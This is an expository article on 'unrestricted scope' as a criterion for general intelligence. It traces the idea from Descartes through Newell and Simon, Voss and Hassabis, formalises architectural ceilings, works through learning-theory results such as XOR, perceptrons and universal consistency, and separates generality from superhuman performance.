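# Unrestricted Scope as a Criterion for General Intelligence

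## What the criterion says and where it comes from

General intelligence is the capacity to cope with many different kinds of task, as opposed to skill at one of them. Researchers have proposed many criteria for it, most of which measure what a system can do now, such as hold a conversation, pass examinations, or do work that people are paid for. Under the criterion of unrestricted scope, a system has general intelligence, regardless of its current performance, if nothing in its construction would stop it from improving at any kind of task, given enough practice, time and memory, up to the best performance possible at that task.

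Some of the criterion's results look odd at first. By this criterion, a child who learned the rules of chess this morning and still forgets how the knight moves has a claim to general intelligence, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in May 1997, has none. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, it could evaluate 200 million chess positions per second. But the child can go on to learn French, long division and how to cheer up a friend, and Deep Blue could never have learned any of these, however long it ran. Kasparov said he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect", which is a natural thing to say if one judges by performance.

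### The terms

A *domain* is a field of tasks that one can do better or worse, such as chess, translation or proving theorems. A system's *scope* is the set of domains in which it can perform or learn to perform. Deep Blue's scope includes only chess, while the child's also includes French and many domains she has never tried.

Scope depends on *architecture*, the fixed part of a system. The architecture consists of the system's inputs and outputs, the form its knowledge can take, its memory, its way of computing, and its learning rule, if it has one. *Resources* are whatever one can increase without changing the architecture. They include data, practice, computing time, and memory if the design allows for more of it.

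Deep Blue's understanding of chess was largely architecture in this sense. Murray Campbell, one of its developers, recalled in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that before the 1997 match the team put more knowledge about good and bad positions into special-purpose hardware. IBM also reports that Deep Blue's "architecture" later found wide use in financial modelling. Engineers built those other systems by borrowing its design for examining huge numbers of possibilities quickly, but Deep Blue itself never learned anything about share prices. When people have to rebuild a machine before it can enter a new domain, they extend their own scope rather than the machine's.

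*Current performance* is how well a system does in a domain now, and *reachable performance* is the level it approaches there as its resources grow without limit. A *ceiling* is a reachable performance below the best that any possible system could reach in that domain, though this definition needs tightening before anyone can apply it to a hard case. Deep Blue's current and reachable performance in translation are both zero, because a thousand extra processors would only have let it look at more chess positions. It may have no ceiling in chess, since a machine that searches through possible moves generally plays better the further it can search. The child is bad at chess and worse at translation, but neither weakness is a ceiling, because she has barely started learning.

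A system has *unrestricted scope* when it has no ceiling in any domain. This is more demanding than the phrase suggests, because a system that could learn a little in every domain but no more would fail despite its very wide scope.

A *narrow system* is one whose architecture confines it to one domain or a few. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an artificial system with general intelligence, but researchers agree on very little beyond that. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) reports vastly different opinions about what the term refers to and lists eight notions of generality used in machine learning. The list includes a contrast between a system that people could train for "any task" and a system that can perform many tasks fixed in advance. Unrestricted scope describes the first kind of system. *Superintelligence*,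 as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014, is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. This definition sets a very high standard of performance, which neither Deep Blue nor the child meets, since Deep Blue outperformed humans in only one domain and the child outperforms hardly anyone.

### The sources of the idea

The criterion is a reconstruction from the work of several authors. None of them stated all of it, and some had entirely different aims.

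In *Discourse on the method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked like humans and imitated our actions as closely as practically possible. He thought two tests would still distinguish them from people. The first was conversation. A machine might cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human can. The second was range. A machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at something else, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. He called reason "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas the parts of a machine need "a particular arrangement for each particular action".

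The underlying argument is that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action and life presents more occasions than anyone could list, so it is "morally impossible" (the period's idiom for impossible for all practical purposes) for one machine to contain enough arrangements to handle them all.

Descartes also saw that excelling at a task does not prove that something has a mind. Many animals show more skill than humans at certain tasks and none at all at others. If doing better at something were proof of a mind, he argued, those animals would have more reason than any of us and would surpass us in everything. He concluded instead that they work as a clock does, which is made of wheels and weights but keeps time better than people do. The same argument applies to Deep Blue. His standard for humans does not depend on talent either, since the people he calls dull meet it along with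 the clever ones.

Descartes compares what people can do with what machines can do, but he has no worked-out way to separate a task that a creature hasn't learned yet from one it could never learn. The child who knows some chess and no French has an uneven record too. By the reasoning Descartes applied to animals, her lack of French would count against her, though it plainly shouldn't, because lessons would fix it. He comes close to this distinction when he observes that people born deaf lack the organs that others use in speaking, yet invent signs of their own accord, and that those who live with them have leisure to learn the language. That people can extend their range without those organs is the sort of fact the criterion needs, but Descartes used it only to show that animals lack reason. He had no notion of resources, or of a level that a learner approaches with practice.

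His numerical argument also assumes that a machine needs a separate physical arrangement for every job, which has since proved false. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described a simple abstract computer, now called a Turing machine, with a small fixed control unit and an unlimited tape for data. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can do what any other Turing machine would do if given a description of that machine on their tape. The arrangement for each action can therefore be stored as data, and one device can hold as many of these as its memory allows.

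Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, built a theory of intelligence on this foundation in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the lecture they gave on receiving the 1975 Turing Award. The paper's main claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis, is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that holds symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action. This means that in any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

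Newell and Simon's hypothesis comes close to the criterion in two ways. First, it is explicitly a claim about architecture, and several of their conditions on a symbol system amount to a ban on built-in restrictions. A symbol may stand for any expression, there must be processes that can create any expression and alter it in arbitrary ways, and the number of expressions the system can hold must be essentially unbounded. Second, they explain "sufficient" in terms of potential, saying that any symbol system that is large enough "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence". A system may therefore meet the requirements for general intelligence while exhibiting little of it.

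They also distinguished level from range when they described progress. They reported that programs were performing better in particular domains and that the set of domains was widening. Early chess programs counted as successes if they played legally and with some sign of purpose. Somewhat later they reached the level of human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years they began to compete with serious amateurs. A program from the middle of that period makes a cleaner comparison with the child than Deep Blue does, because the program and the child play equally badly and differ only in what else they could come to do.

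The phrase "can be organized further" does not specify who does the organising. Newell and Simon described the usual method of their field as choosing a task that requires intelligence and then building a program for it, so in practice a programmer did the organising. But if that were enough, nearly every computer would have unrestricted scope. Newell and Simon remarked that a symbol system bears a strong family resemblance to all general-purpose computers, and anyone with the right software can further organise an office computer that has nothing installed on it. The criterion therefore counts the learning rule as part of the architecture, and treats loading a new program as creating a new system rather than improving the old one.

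Their definition has other gaps. It uses humans as the standard, so it excludes any domain that no human could ever master. It also allows for "limits of speed and complexity" without specifying how large those limits can be. A system that failed on every problem above a certain complexity would have ceilings in many domains, and the definition doesn't settle whether it would still qualify.

Newell and Simon looked for mechanisms that would work across tasks, and they cited the General Problem Solver, perhaps the first program to separate methods of problem solving from the details of any given problem. It broke a goal into subgoals, then kept dividing those until simple rules of thumb could handle them. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, granted that the program solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but denied that these were really general problems,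 because "there is no learning involved".

The researchers who revived general intelligence as a research aim in the 2000s put learning at the centre. Peter Voss, who was then building a prototype of such a system, made the position especially clear. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) defines general intelligence as the domain-independent skills that a system needs to acquire a wide range of domain-specific ones, or "the ability to learn anything (in principle)". On this account, general intelligence is marked by the ability to acquire and improve knowledge and skills, rather than by already having many of them. Voss contrasted built-in skill with adaptivity, the ability to deal with changing and novel requirements. He expected that a complete, well-designed AGI could acquire skill in a new domain up to a limit set only by "processing and storage capacity", which comes very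 close to correctly separating architecture from resources.

Voss, who also used Deep Blue as an example, wrote that it would not have become chess champion, all other things being equal, if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness. Adaptivity reduces efficiency, so Deep Blue's strength at chess and its uselessness at everything else may have the same cause.

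Voss is inconsistent about what "anything" covers. He first refers to the ability to learn anything, but a few lines later he refers to an ability to acquire "a virtually unlimited range" of specialised abilities, and then to a continuum of generality that runs from hard-wired responses through the flexibility of a dog to human learning. Degrees can describe how wide a scope is, but they fit badly with a criterion that a system fails if it has even one limit. His only evidence that a system without limits is possible is the human mind, and a sceptic would want him to show that humans have unrestricted scope.

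Goertzel and Pennachin, whose volume reprinted Voss's essay, used AGI to mean, "loosely speaking", systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and can learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. This definition does not require systems to work in every domain, but it adds a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, which the criterion does not require. They contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", programs for specific jobs such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases. They also rejected the label "human-level intelligence", and with it the human standard Newell and Simon had relied on, because human competence varies so much from task to task that it gives no usable measure for a machine built differently. They conceded that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term.

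Gubrud used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" in 1997, before Goertzel and Pennachin, who believed that they were naming the field for the first time. He meant something different by it. His definition, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can acquire general knowledge. The standard is mostly one of performance, since what matters is that the systems can replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

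The most compact recent version comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in a public dispute with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was then leaving Meta. LeCun had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that the architecture of a general system is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts. His sentence covers architecture, learning and resources, and "computable" gives "anything" a definite meaning that it lacked in Voss.

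Hassabis's sentence does not specify how well a system must be able to learn. A system might be able to learn chess, translation, mathematics and anything else it was taught, but level off in each at the standard of a decent amateur, no matter how much more time and memory it got. In an ordinary sense of "learn", it can learn anything. It would also meet Voss's definition, since he too wrote of acquiring and improving abilities but did not specify how far the improvement must be able to go. This system fails the criterion of unrestricted scope in every domain it has entered, because some other possible system could do better there and no amount of practice would close the gap.

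## What counts as a ceiling set by the architecture

The system that levels off at a decent amateur's standard is an easy case because the levelling off is part of its description. With a real system, observers have only the scores so far, and a low score may come from a ceiling, a slow start, or a task at which nobody could do better. To tell these apart, observers need a definition they can calculate with.

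### The formula

Let P(S, d, r) be the score that system S gets on average in domain d with resources r. The letter r covers all the system's resources at once. The score is an average because a learner may be lucky or unlucky in the examples it meets. Reachable performance is then

R(S, d) = sup P(S, d, r) over all r,

where the supremum, or sup, of a set of scores is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Let B(d) be the supremum of R(S′, d) over all possible systems S′, which is the best that any possible system could reach in the domain. System S has a ceiling in d when

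R(S, d) < B(d),

and it has unrestricted scope when R(S, d) = B(d) for every domain d.

The formula uses a supremum instead of a highest score because a learner may keep approaching a level without ever reaching it. If the best possible score in some domain is 100 percent, a learner that scores 60 − 30/n percent after n rounds of practice approaches 60 percent but never reaches it, and another that scores 100 − 1000/(n + 9) percent approaches 100 percent in the same way.

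| Rounds (n) | 60 − 30/n | 100 − 1000/(n + 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 47.4 |
| 15 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| 100 | 59.7 | 90.8 |
| 1,000 | 59.97 | 99.0 |

The learner in the middle column improves in every round but never reaches 60, so it has a ceiling. The other learner never reaches 100, but it gets arbitrarily close, so it has no ceiling. Someone who compared them after ten rounds would favor the one with the ceiling. A longer test wouldn't solve this problem, because any finite series of scores fits some curves that level off and others that rise sharply later. Showing whether a ceiling exists therefore requires reasoning from the architecture.

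Steady improvement isn't necessary either. In *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi call a learning rule "smart" if more data never raises its average error in any domain. A rule that ignores its input and always gives the most common answer so far is smart by this definition, but useless. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the most similar example in memory, isn't smart. In a case they construct, its error rises from 18 percent with one example to about 19 percent with two, though it falls towards zero in the long run. The supremum ignores temporary dips in performance like this one.

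Testing for a ceiling set by the architecture also requires increasing resources together. If data grows but computing time doesn't, scores may stall, but the system might still improve with more of both.

### One amount for each domain, or one for all

The criterion of unrestricted scope requires that, for every domain d and every margin, however small, some amount of resources brings the system within that margin of B(d). This amount can differ between domains. The criterion does not require a single amount that works for all domains at once, which would be a stronger condition. The weaker condition can hold when the stronger one fails, just as every whole number has a larger one although no whole number is larger than all the others.

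No learner could satisfy the stronger one, as a theorem in the book by Devroye and colleagues establishes. Imagine a table with K entries, each of which has the label 0 or 1. Someone filled in the labels by tossing a coin. The learner sees n entries, drawn at random, with their labels, and then has to give the label of another random entry. If that entry was not among its examples, it can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. The chance that the entry was not among them is (1 − 1/K)^n, so the average error is at least

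½ (1 − 1/K)^n.

With a hundred million examples and a table of ten billion entries, the learner's average error rate is 49.5 percent, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Since this is an average over all the ways of filling in the table, the learner must do at least this badly on some particular table, even though that table is itself a perfect answer.

None of this is a ceiling. Given a trillion examples from the same table, a learner that simply memorised them would make almost no mistakes. A trillion examples would be far too few for a long enough table, but for any table, some number of examples is enough for the memoriser. Similarly, no fixed number of lessons would cover every language, and nobody thinks less of a child's ability to learn languages for that reason.

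As with resources, requiring one system for all domains is different from requiring some system for each domain. Engineers could presumably build separate specialised programs for a great many domains, each with no ceiling in its own, as Deep Blue may have none in chess, but the criterion requires a single system with no ceiling in any domain.

### Three kinds of error

Learning theorists divide a system's shortfall according to its cause. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the gap between a trained system and the best possible predictor as a sum of three terms:

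E = E_app + E_est + E_opt.

Approximation error, E_app, is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best one that the architecture can express with any parameter values. Estimation error, E_est, arises because the system chooses the predictor that best fits a limited training sample, and that predictor may do worse on new cases than another the architecture can express. Optimisation error, E_opt, is the further loss when the search stops before it finds the best fit to the training data.

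Fitting a straight line to points that follow a curve produces all three kinds of error. Even the best line misses the bend. A line fitted to ten noisy points will probably have the wrong slope, and a computer that stops its calculation early will return a line that isn't quite the best fit to those ten points.

More data shrinks the estimation error. For a family of predictors that depends linearly on d adjustable numbers, Bottou and Bousquet give a bound proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve the bound. More computing time shrinks the optimisation error. Neither helps with the bend in the curve. That requires a richer family of predictors, which raises the estimation error. An architecture with no ceiling may therefore do worse on a small sample than one with a low ceiling. When computing time is the limit, the methods that are worst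 at minimising error on the training data give the best results on new cases in their analysis, because they get through more examples in the time available.

A ceiling is often approximation error, but the other two kinds of error can also persist with unlimited resources. The analysis by Bottou and Bousquet assumes a problem with a single lowest point, which the search always reaches. Networks with several layers generally have no such guarantee, and if a search gets permanently stuck in a poor solution, more computing time won't help.

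Estimation error can be permanent too. Suppose that the right answer is "yes" in 80 percent of cases, at random, and that the input carries no information about which cases these are. The best policy is to say "yes" every time and be wrong 20 percent of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the answer of one stored example, so it is wrong whenever the new case and the stored one differ, which happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of cases. More examples would not lower this figure. The rule can represent "always yes", since it would give that answer if every stored example were a "yes", so the extra error comes from relying on a single noisy example. According to Devroye and colleagues, the error of any such rule that uses a fixed number of neighbours converges to a value between the best possible error and twice that error.

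In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) warns that unlimited training data lets experimenters "buy" arbitrary levels of skill for a system. That is a good reason not to treat skill as a measure of intelligence, but more data can raise a system's skill only if its architecture can use the data, and this architecture can't.

### XOR and the perceptron

The best-known ceiling in machine learning occurs in a domain with only four cases. The function XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1.

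A linear threshold unit, the simplest artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is zero or more. To get all four cases right, it would need

- b < 0, for both switches off,
- w₁ + b ≥ 0, for only the first on,
- w₂ + b ≥ 0, for only the second on,
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, for both on.

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, while adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. Both can't be true, so no weights work. The unit can still get three of the four cases right. With both weights at 1 and b at −1, it fails only when both switches are on. If the four cases are equally common, its reachable performance is 75 percent, and the best possible is 100 percent.

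Adding a hidden layer, two units between the inputs and the output, removes the ceiling. One hidden unit outputs 1 if at least one switch is on, and the other outputs 1 only if both are. The output unit subtracts the second signal from the first and outputs 1 if the result is at least 1. This gives the right answer in all four cases.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved much more general results of this kind. Their perceptron takes as input a picture made of points that are on or off. Each of its detectors examines some of the points, and a final threshold unit weighs the detectors' outputs. They defined the order of a property of the picture as the smallest number *k* for which the perceptron can compute that property using detectors that each examine at most *k* points.

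For parity, the property of having an odd number of points on, the order is the total number of points. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the picture keeps every answer correct. The final sum then becomes a polynomial in the number of points that are on, and its degree is at most the largest number of points that any one detector depends on. To be always right, the sum must cross the threshold between 0 and 1 points, again between 1 and 2, and so on up to the full picture. A polynomial of degree k can do this at most k times, so some detector must depend on every point. XOR is parity for a picture of two points, which is why a unit that weighs its inputs one at a time can't compute it.

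Minsky and Papert showed that the order of connectedness, the number of points at least one detector must examine for the machine to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points in the picture. If each detector can examine only a fixed number of points, then on a large enough picture the machine will misjudge some figures, whatever its weights.

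These theorems soon circulated in a cruder form. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of university lecture notes, compares them with what people came to believe. The result that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR became a belief that neural networks cannot, and the result about connectedness became a belief that neural networks are useless for vision. Papert (1988) wrote that readers had taken the book as proof that the whole neural approach was dead, when it had shown much less. A proof of a ceiling applies to the architecture in the proof, so it may not apply to a machine with one more layer.

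Although people in 1969 could write down the weights that solve XOR, as above, nobody knew an efficient general way to train networks with hidden layers to find such weights. If an architecture can express a solution but its learning rule can't find it, that solution doesn't improve the performance the network can reach through training.

### What the universality theorems establish

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved results now called universal approximation theorems. Roughly, a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, if the layer has enough units. The theorems do not prove that such networks have no ceiling.

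For each function and each degree of accuracy, some number of units is enough for a network to approximate the function that closely, but no single number is enough for all functions and all degrees of accuracy. A network of fixed size will therefore still have approximation error on some functions. Whether that error is a ceiling depends on what counts as a resource. If the design adds units as its data grow, the units are a form of memory and the system may have no ceiling. If an engineer has to build a bigger network, that network is a new system, and the error is a ceiling on the original one.

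The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not how a learning rule would find them or how many examples it would need. They apply only within the bounded region, so a network that adds numbers up to a thousand almost perfectly may do very badly on numbers around a million.

Universal consistency is a much stronger property because it also covers the learning process. A learning rule is universally consistent if, as examples accumulate, its average error approaches the lowest that any predictor could have, for every possible distribution of cases. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, first proved that such a rule exists, using a slightly modified form of nearest neighbours. The rule takes a majority vote among the k most similar examples, where k grows with the number of examples n, but slowly enough that k/n shrinks to zero. The square root of n is a suitable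 choice for k, giving 100 neighbours for ten thousand examples (1 percent) and 1,000 for a million (0.1 percent). As the number of votes grows, it cancels out the noise that kept the single-neighbour rule's error at 32 percent. Because the neighbours are a shrinking share of the data, they also become more similar to the case being classified.

"Every possible distribution" includes some very odd ones. Devroye and colleagues describe a domain in which half the numbers come from a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, with early entries much more common than later ones, and the other half come from anywhere in the interval. The learner has to tell which numbers are fractions. No one could settle this from finitely many digits, but even the single-neighbour rule's error tends to zero, because a modest number of fractions account for most of the draws from the list and keep turning up in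 the data.

Stone's theorem covers only domains where each case consists of a fixed number of measurements and the cases come independently from a source that doesn't change. Chess and conversation don't fit, because each move or remark affects what comes next. For problems that do fit, the theorem shows that a single learner can learn without a ceiling across an enormous range, most of which nobody has thought of.

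Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, prove the same property for a neural network classifier trained with the logistic loss, a standard measure of error. They build on the observation that a wide enough network can fit any number of data points exactly, so here too the network must be able to grow.

Universal consistency does not guarantee any particular rate of learning. Devroye and colleagues consider any sequence of positive numbers that starts no higher than 1/16 and shrinks to zero, however slowly. They prove that for every learning rule there is a domain in which a perfect predictor exists but the rule's average error is at least as large as the sequence at every sample size. One such sequence starts at about 6 percent and falls to 0.6 percent after a billion examples and 0.3 percent after ten billion billion. This result is stronger than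 the one in the coin-toss table, where the bad domain changed with the number of examples, because here a single domain makes the rule slow at every sample size. Both results are about worst cases, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all domains.

For some classes of predictors, a learning speed can be guaranteed if the learner is compared only with the best predictor in the class. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) examines how fast the gap between the two closes when the speed may depend on the domain, and finds four possibilities. If the class is finite, the gap closes exponentially fast. Some infinite classes allow nearly exponential speed, some allow a gap that shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and the rest force arbitrarily slow learning in some domains. Rules of the form "yes if the number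 is at least a" allow nearly exponential speed when the numbers are whole, but only the faster-than-1/√n rate when they can be any real number.

Hanneke and Moran recount an older result that a guarantee can hold for all domains at once exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every combination. For a threshold unit with two inputs it is three, since the unit can label three well-placed points in all eight ways but no four points in all sixteen. A class with a finite VC dimension must have approximation error in some domain. If it had none anywhere, one sample size would bring the learner close to the best possible performance in every domain, which the coin-toss table rules out. So an architecture with a learning schedule for all domains has a ceiling in some of them, and the lack of such a schedule is not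 evidence of a ceiling.

### Where a barrier can sit

A ceiling can come from any part of the architecture, and the inputs are perhaps the easiest part to overlook. Suppose that a program diagnoses an illness from body temperature alone, that the lowest possible error rate from temperature is 20 percent, and that a blood test would cut this to 5 percent. If the program uses Stone's rule, its error rate will approach 20 percent and stay there. The program therefore has a ceiling in the domain of diagnosing patients, but not in the domain of diagnosing from temperature. Any claim about ceilings has to specify what information the domain makes available. Outputs can also limit a system, since a program that can only answer yes or no cannot write a translation.

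In the XOR example, the barrier is the form that knowledge can take. Memory can also be a barrier, because an architecture may be able to express an answer in principle but have no room to store it. Stone's rule stores every example it has seen, and it would have ceilings again if it had room for only a thousand. Perceptrons can need weights that are too large to store. Minsky and Papert showed that to compute parity on 31 points and clear the threshold by a margin of 1, a perceptron needs a weight of at least 2³⁰, or about a billion, and each further point doubles the requirement. If the machine stores its weights with a fixed number of digits, it will eventually have too few to hold the weight it needs.

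Some architectures allow only a fixed number of computing steps before they must answer. Minsky and Papert also showed that connectedness, which is hard for perceptrons, is easy for a small program that moves around the picture and remembers just two positions at a time. But the program needs more steps for a larger picture, and if its design stopped it after a thousand steps, a faster processor would only make it reach that limit sooner. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, raise the same worry because they do a limited amount of computation for each piece of text they produce.

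Finally, the learning rule may be unable to change the part that needs changing. The training procedure that Minsky and Papert studied adjusted only the final unit's weights and threshold and left the detectors fixed. If each detector passes on a single input, such a machine will never learn XOR. An engineer could solve the problem by replacing the detectors by hand, but that would not count as the machine learning to solve it.

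Inferring a ceiling from one component in isolation is risky, because another component can sometimes remove the barrier. For example, if a system can write notes and read them back later, the notes serve as memory, as the tape does for a Turing machine.

### Limits that bind every reasoner

The formula compares a system with the best possible one, so a limit shared by all possible systems does not count as a ceiling set by the architecture. For example, no system can average better than 50 percent when predicting fair coin flips, so B(d) is 50 percent in that domain. A system that scores 50 percent there does as well as any system can.

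Undecidable problems are a less obvious case. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If the domain demands a guaranteed verdict on every program, all systems fail, and B(d) already reflects this. If the score is only the share of correct answers on programs from a fixed source, a system can get arbitrarily close to a perfect score by running each program for long enough and guessing that any program still running will never stop. Its only mistakes are the programs that would have stopped later, and their share falls towards zero as the time limit grows, although the system can never tell which guesses were wrong. Undecidability therefore doesn't make one system less general than another under either scoring method. This assumes that a "possible system" must compute in finitely many steps. If hypothetical machines that could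 observe an endless run in finite time also counted as possible, every real system would have a ceiling.

Cryptography provides a harder test. A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, and it is secure if there is no practical way to recover the text from the string. Suppose someone picks a random 300-digit number and publishes its hash. A system with unlimited computing time could try every 300-digit number until one matched, so there is no ceiling under the formula. But no person or system, however intelligent, could realistically find the number with any amount of computing that would fit in the physical universe.

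Inverting a particular hash is hard for almost every system, but a program that simply prints the right number does it instantly. If that program counts as a possible system, then under the physical limit B(d) is 100 percent, and every general reasoner has a ceiling that a one-line program lacks. The same argument works for any number, so it would seem to prove that no general intelligence could exist. But the program succeeds only because its author put the answer in, and it would fail on the next number. The remedy is to define the domain as inverting hashes in general, and to draw the test cases only after the design of every competing system is final. A built-in answer then helps only by luck, and the one-line program does no better than the other systems.

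## Why generality and superhuman performance are different properties

The formula for a ceiling compares a system with the best possible system, and people don't appear in it. Calling a system superhuman requires a human score. Let H(d) be the score of the best human performers in domain d today, and let r₀ be the resources that system S has had so far. S is superhuman in d when

P(S, d, r₀) > H(d),

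and it has unrestricted scope when R(S, d) = B(d) for every d. The inequality concerns one domain and one amount of resources, while the equation concerns every domain and resources without limit. A system can therefore satisfy either condition and fail the other.

### Superhuman but narrow

Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned, but it was still narrow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a late-night phone call would have left Lee tired and improved AlphaGo's chances. AlphaGo could not have found this strategy, because it chose among legal Go moves and had no way to learn about telephones or sleep. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk on the future of AI, Drexler (2018) accordingly called AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go.

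Being superhuman in more domains would not guarantee unrestricted scope. Suppose a machine multiplies numbers of up to a million digits without error but has no room for longer ones. No person comes close to matching it, but it still has a limit, because a machine with extendable memory could multiply longer numbers. A system with limits like this in every domain, all far above human level, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but would fail the criterion in every domain.

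### General but weaker than people

Yudkowsky also argues for the opposite case, a general intelligence below human level, which he calls "infrahuman". He notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can study both and plan a dam with a honeycomb inside. By general intelligence he means whatever lets humans learn so many more domains than chimpanzees can, not the differences between people that IQ tests measure. He says someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not why some pigeons turn faster than others.

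Humans are the only species known to have general intelligence, so people tend to identify it with human-level performance. Yudkowsky thinks this connection may be an accident of evolution. Humans evolved from earlier primates, so a typical person has whatever general intelligence requires and also many specialized mechanisms for walking, throwing stones and outwitting rivals. An engineer might build a mind without those mechanisms. It could learn a very wide variety of domains and still be weaker than a human mind overall, in a way unlike any human disability. He therefore advises against treating "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms.

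Yudkowsky claims only that such a mind is possible for all anyone knows. He doesn't show that the general ability can exist without the special equipment, and his own account gives some reason to doubt it. He says that programmers have to adapt brain areas that evolved for sight and hearing, which is one reason they program so badly. If people learn abstract subjects by reusing old equipment, a mind without that equipment might also lose much of its range. Yudkowsky's sense of "general" is also weaker than unrestricted scope. He means much more widely applicable than a chimpanzee's intelligence, and he denies that this implies an ability to solve every kind of problem. His infrahuman mind could therefore be general in his sense and still be unable to solve some kinds of problems.

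A general learner may perform poorly simply because it has just started learning. Turing (1950) proposed building such a machine deliberately. He wanted a machine that could play the imitation game, a typed conversation in which it tries to pass for a person, and he guessed that this would take no more than a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could write the program in fifty years if none of their work was discarded.

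Turing looked for something quicker than programming an adult's mind, and proposed programming a child's and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. In the criterion's terms, the mechanism is architecture, and education is a resource that fills the sheets. Turing also addressed the apparent paradox that learning can change a machine's rules even though those rules determine how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold for a time, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

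Turing tried teaching a simple machine by reward, which made it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishment, which made it less likely. He taught it a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also noticed that the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information a teacher can convey through them. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. The machine would therefore need a separate channel for language. Turing worried less about eyes and legs, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had received an education once she and her teacher could communicate in both directions.

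The child machine Turing proposed would at first do worse than an adult at almost everything. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he expected most of their ability to come from education. He gave no argument that a child machine could learn without limit, and the notebook to which he compared a child's brain has a finite number of pages.

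### Learning and competence

People use the word "intelligent" for two different things. Drexler writes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that we call a child intelligent because she learns well and an expert intelligent because he is already competent. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but Drexler imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. If this expert still produced brilliant solutions, nobody would deny that he was intelligent.

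AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. They train a system, stop the training, and release a copy that never changes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, but once trained it can do its job without them.

Drexler argues that the standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's definition likewise refers to performance in virtually all domains of interest. Drexler objects that both describe adult competence and so miss much of what people mean by intelligence.

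Good may not have left learning out. Learning is arguably an intellectual activity, so a machine that met his definition would also have to learn better than any person. Good reasoned the same way about engineering when he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Drexler's complaint is stronger against people who see that a particular machine can learn and infer that it performs well, or the reverse. A machine that can learn anything may still perform badly now, and a highly capable one may have stopped learning. Drexler cares mostly about the second case, because anyone who assumes that a highly capable machine must still be learning will also assume that its behaviour could change, which makes it look harder to control than it may be.

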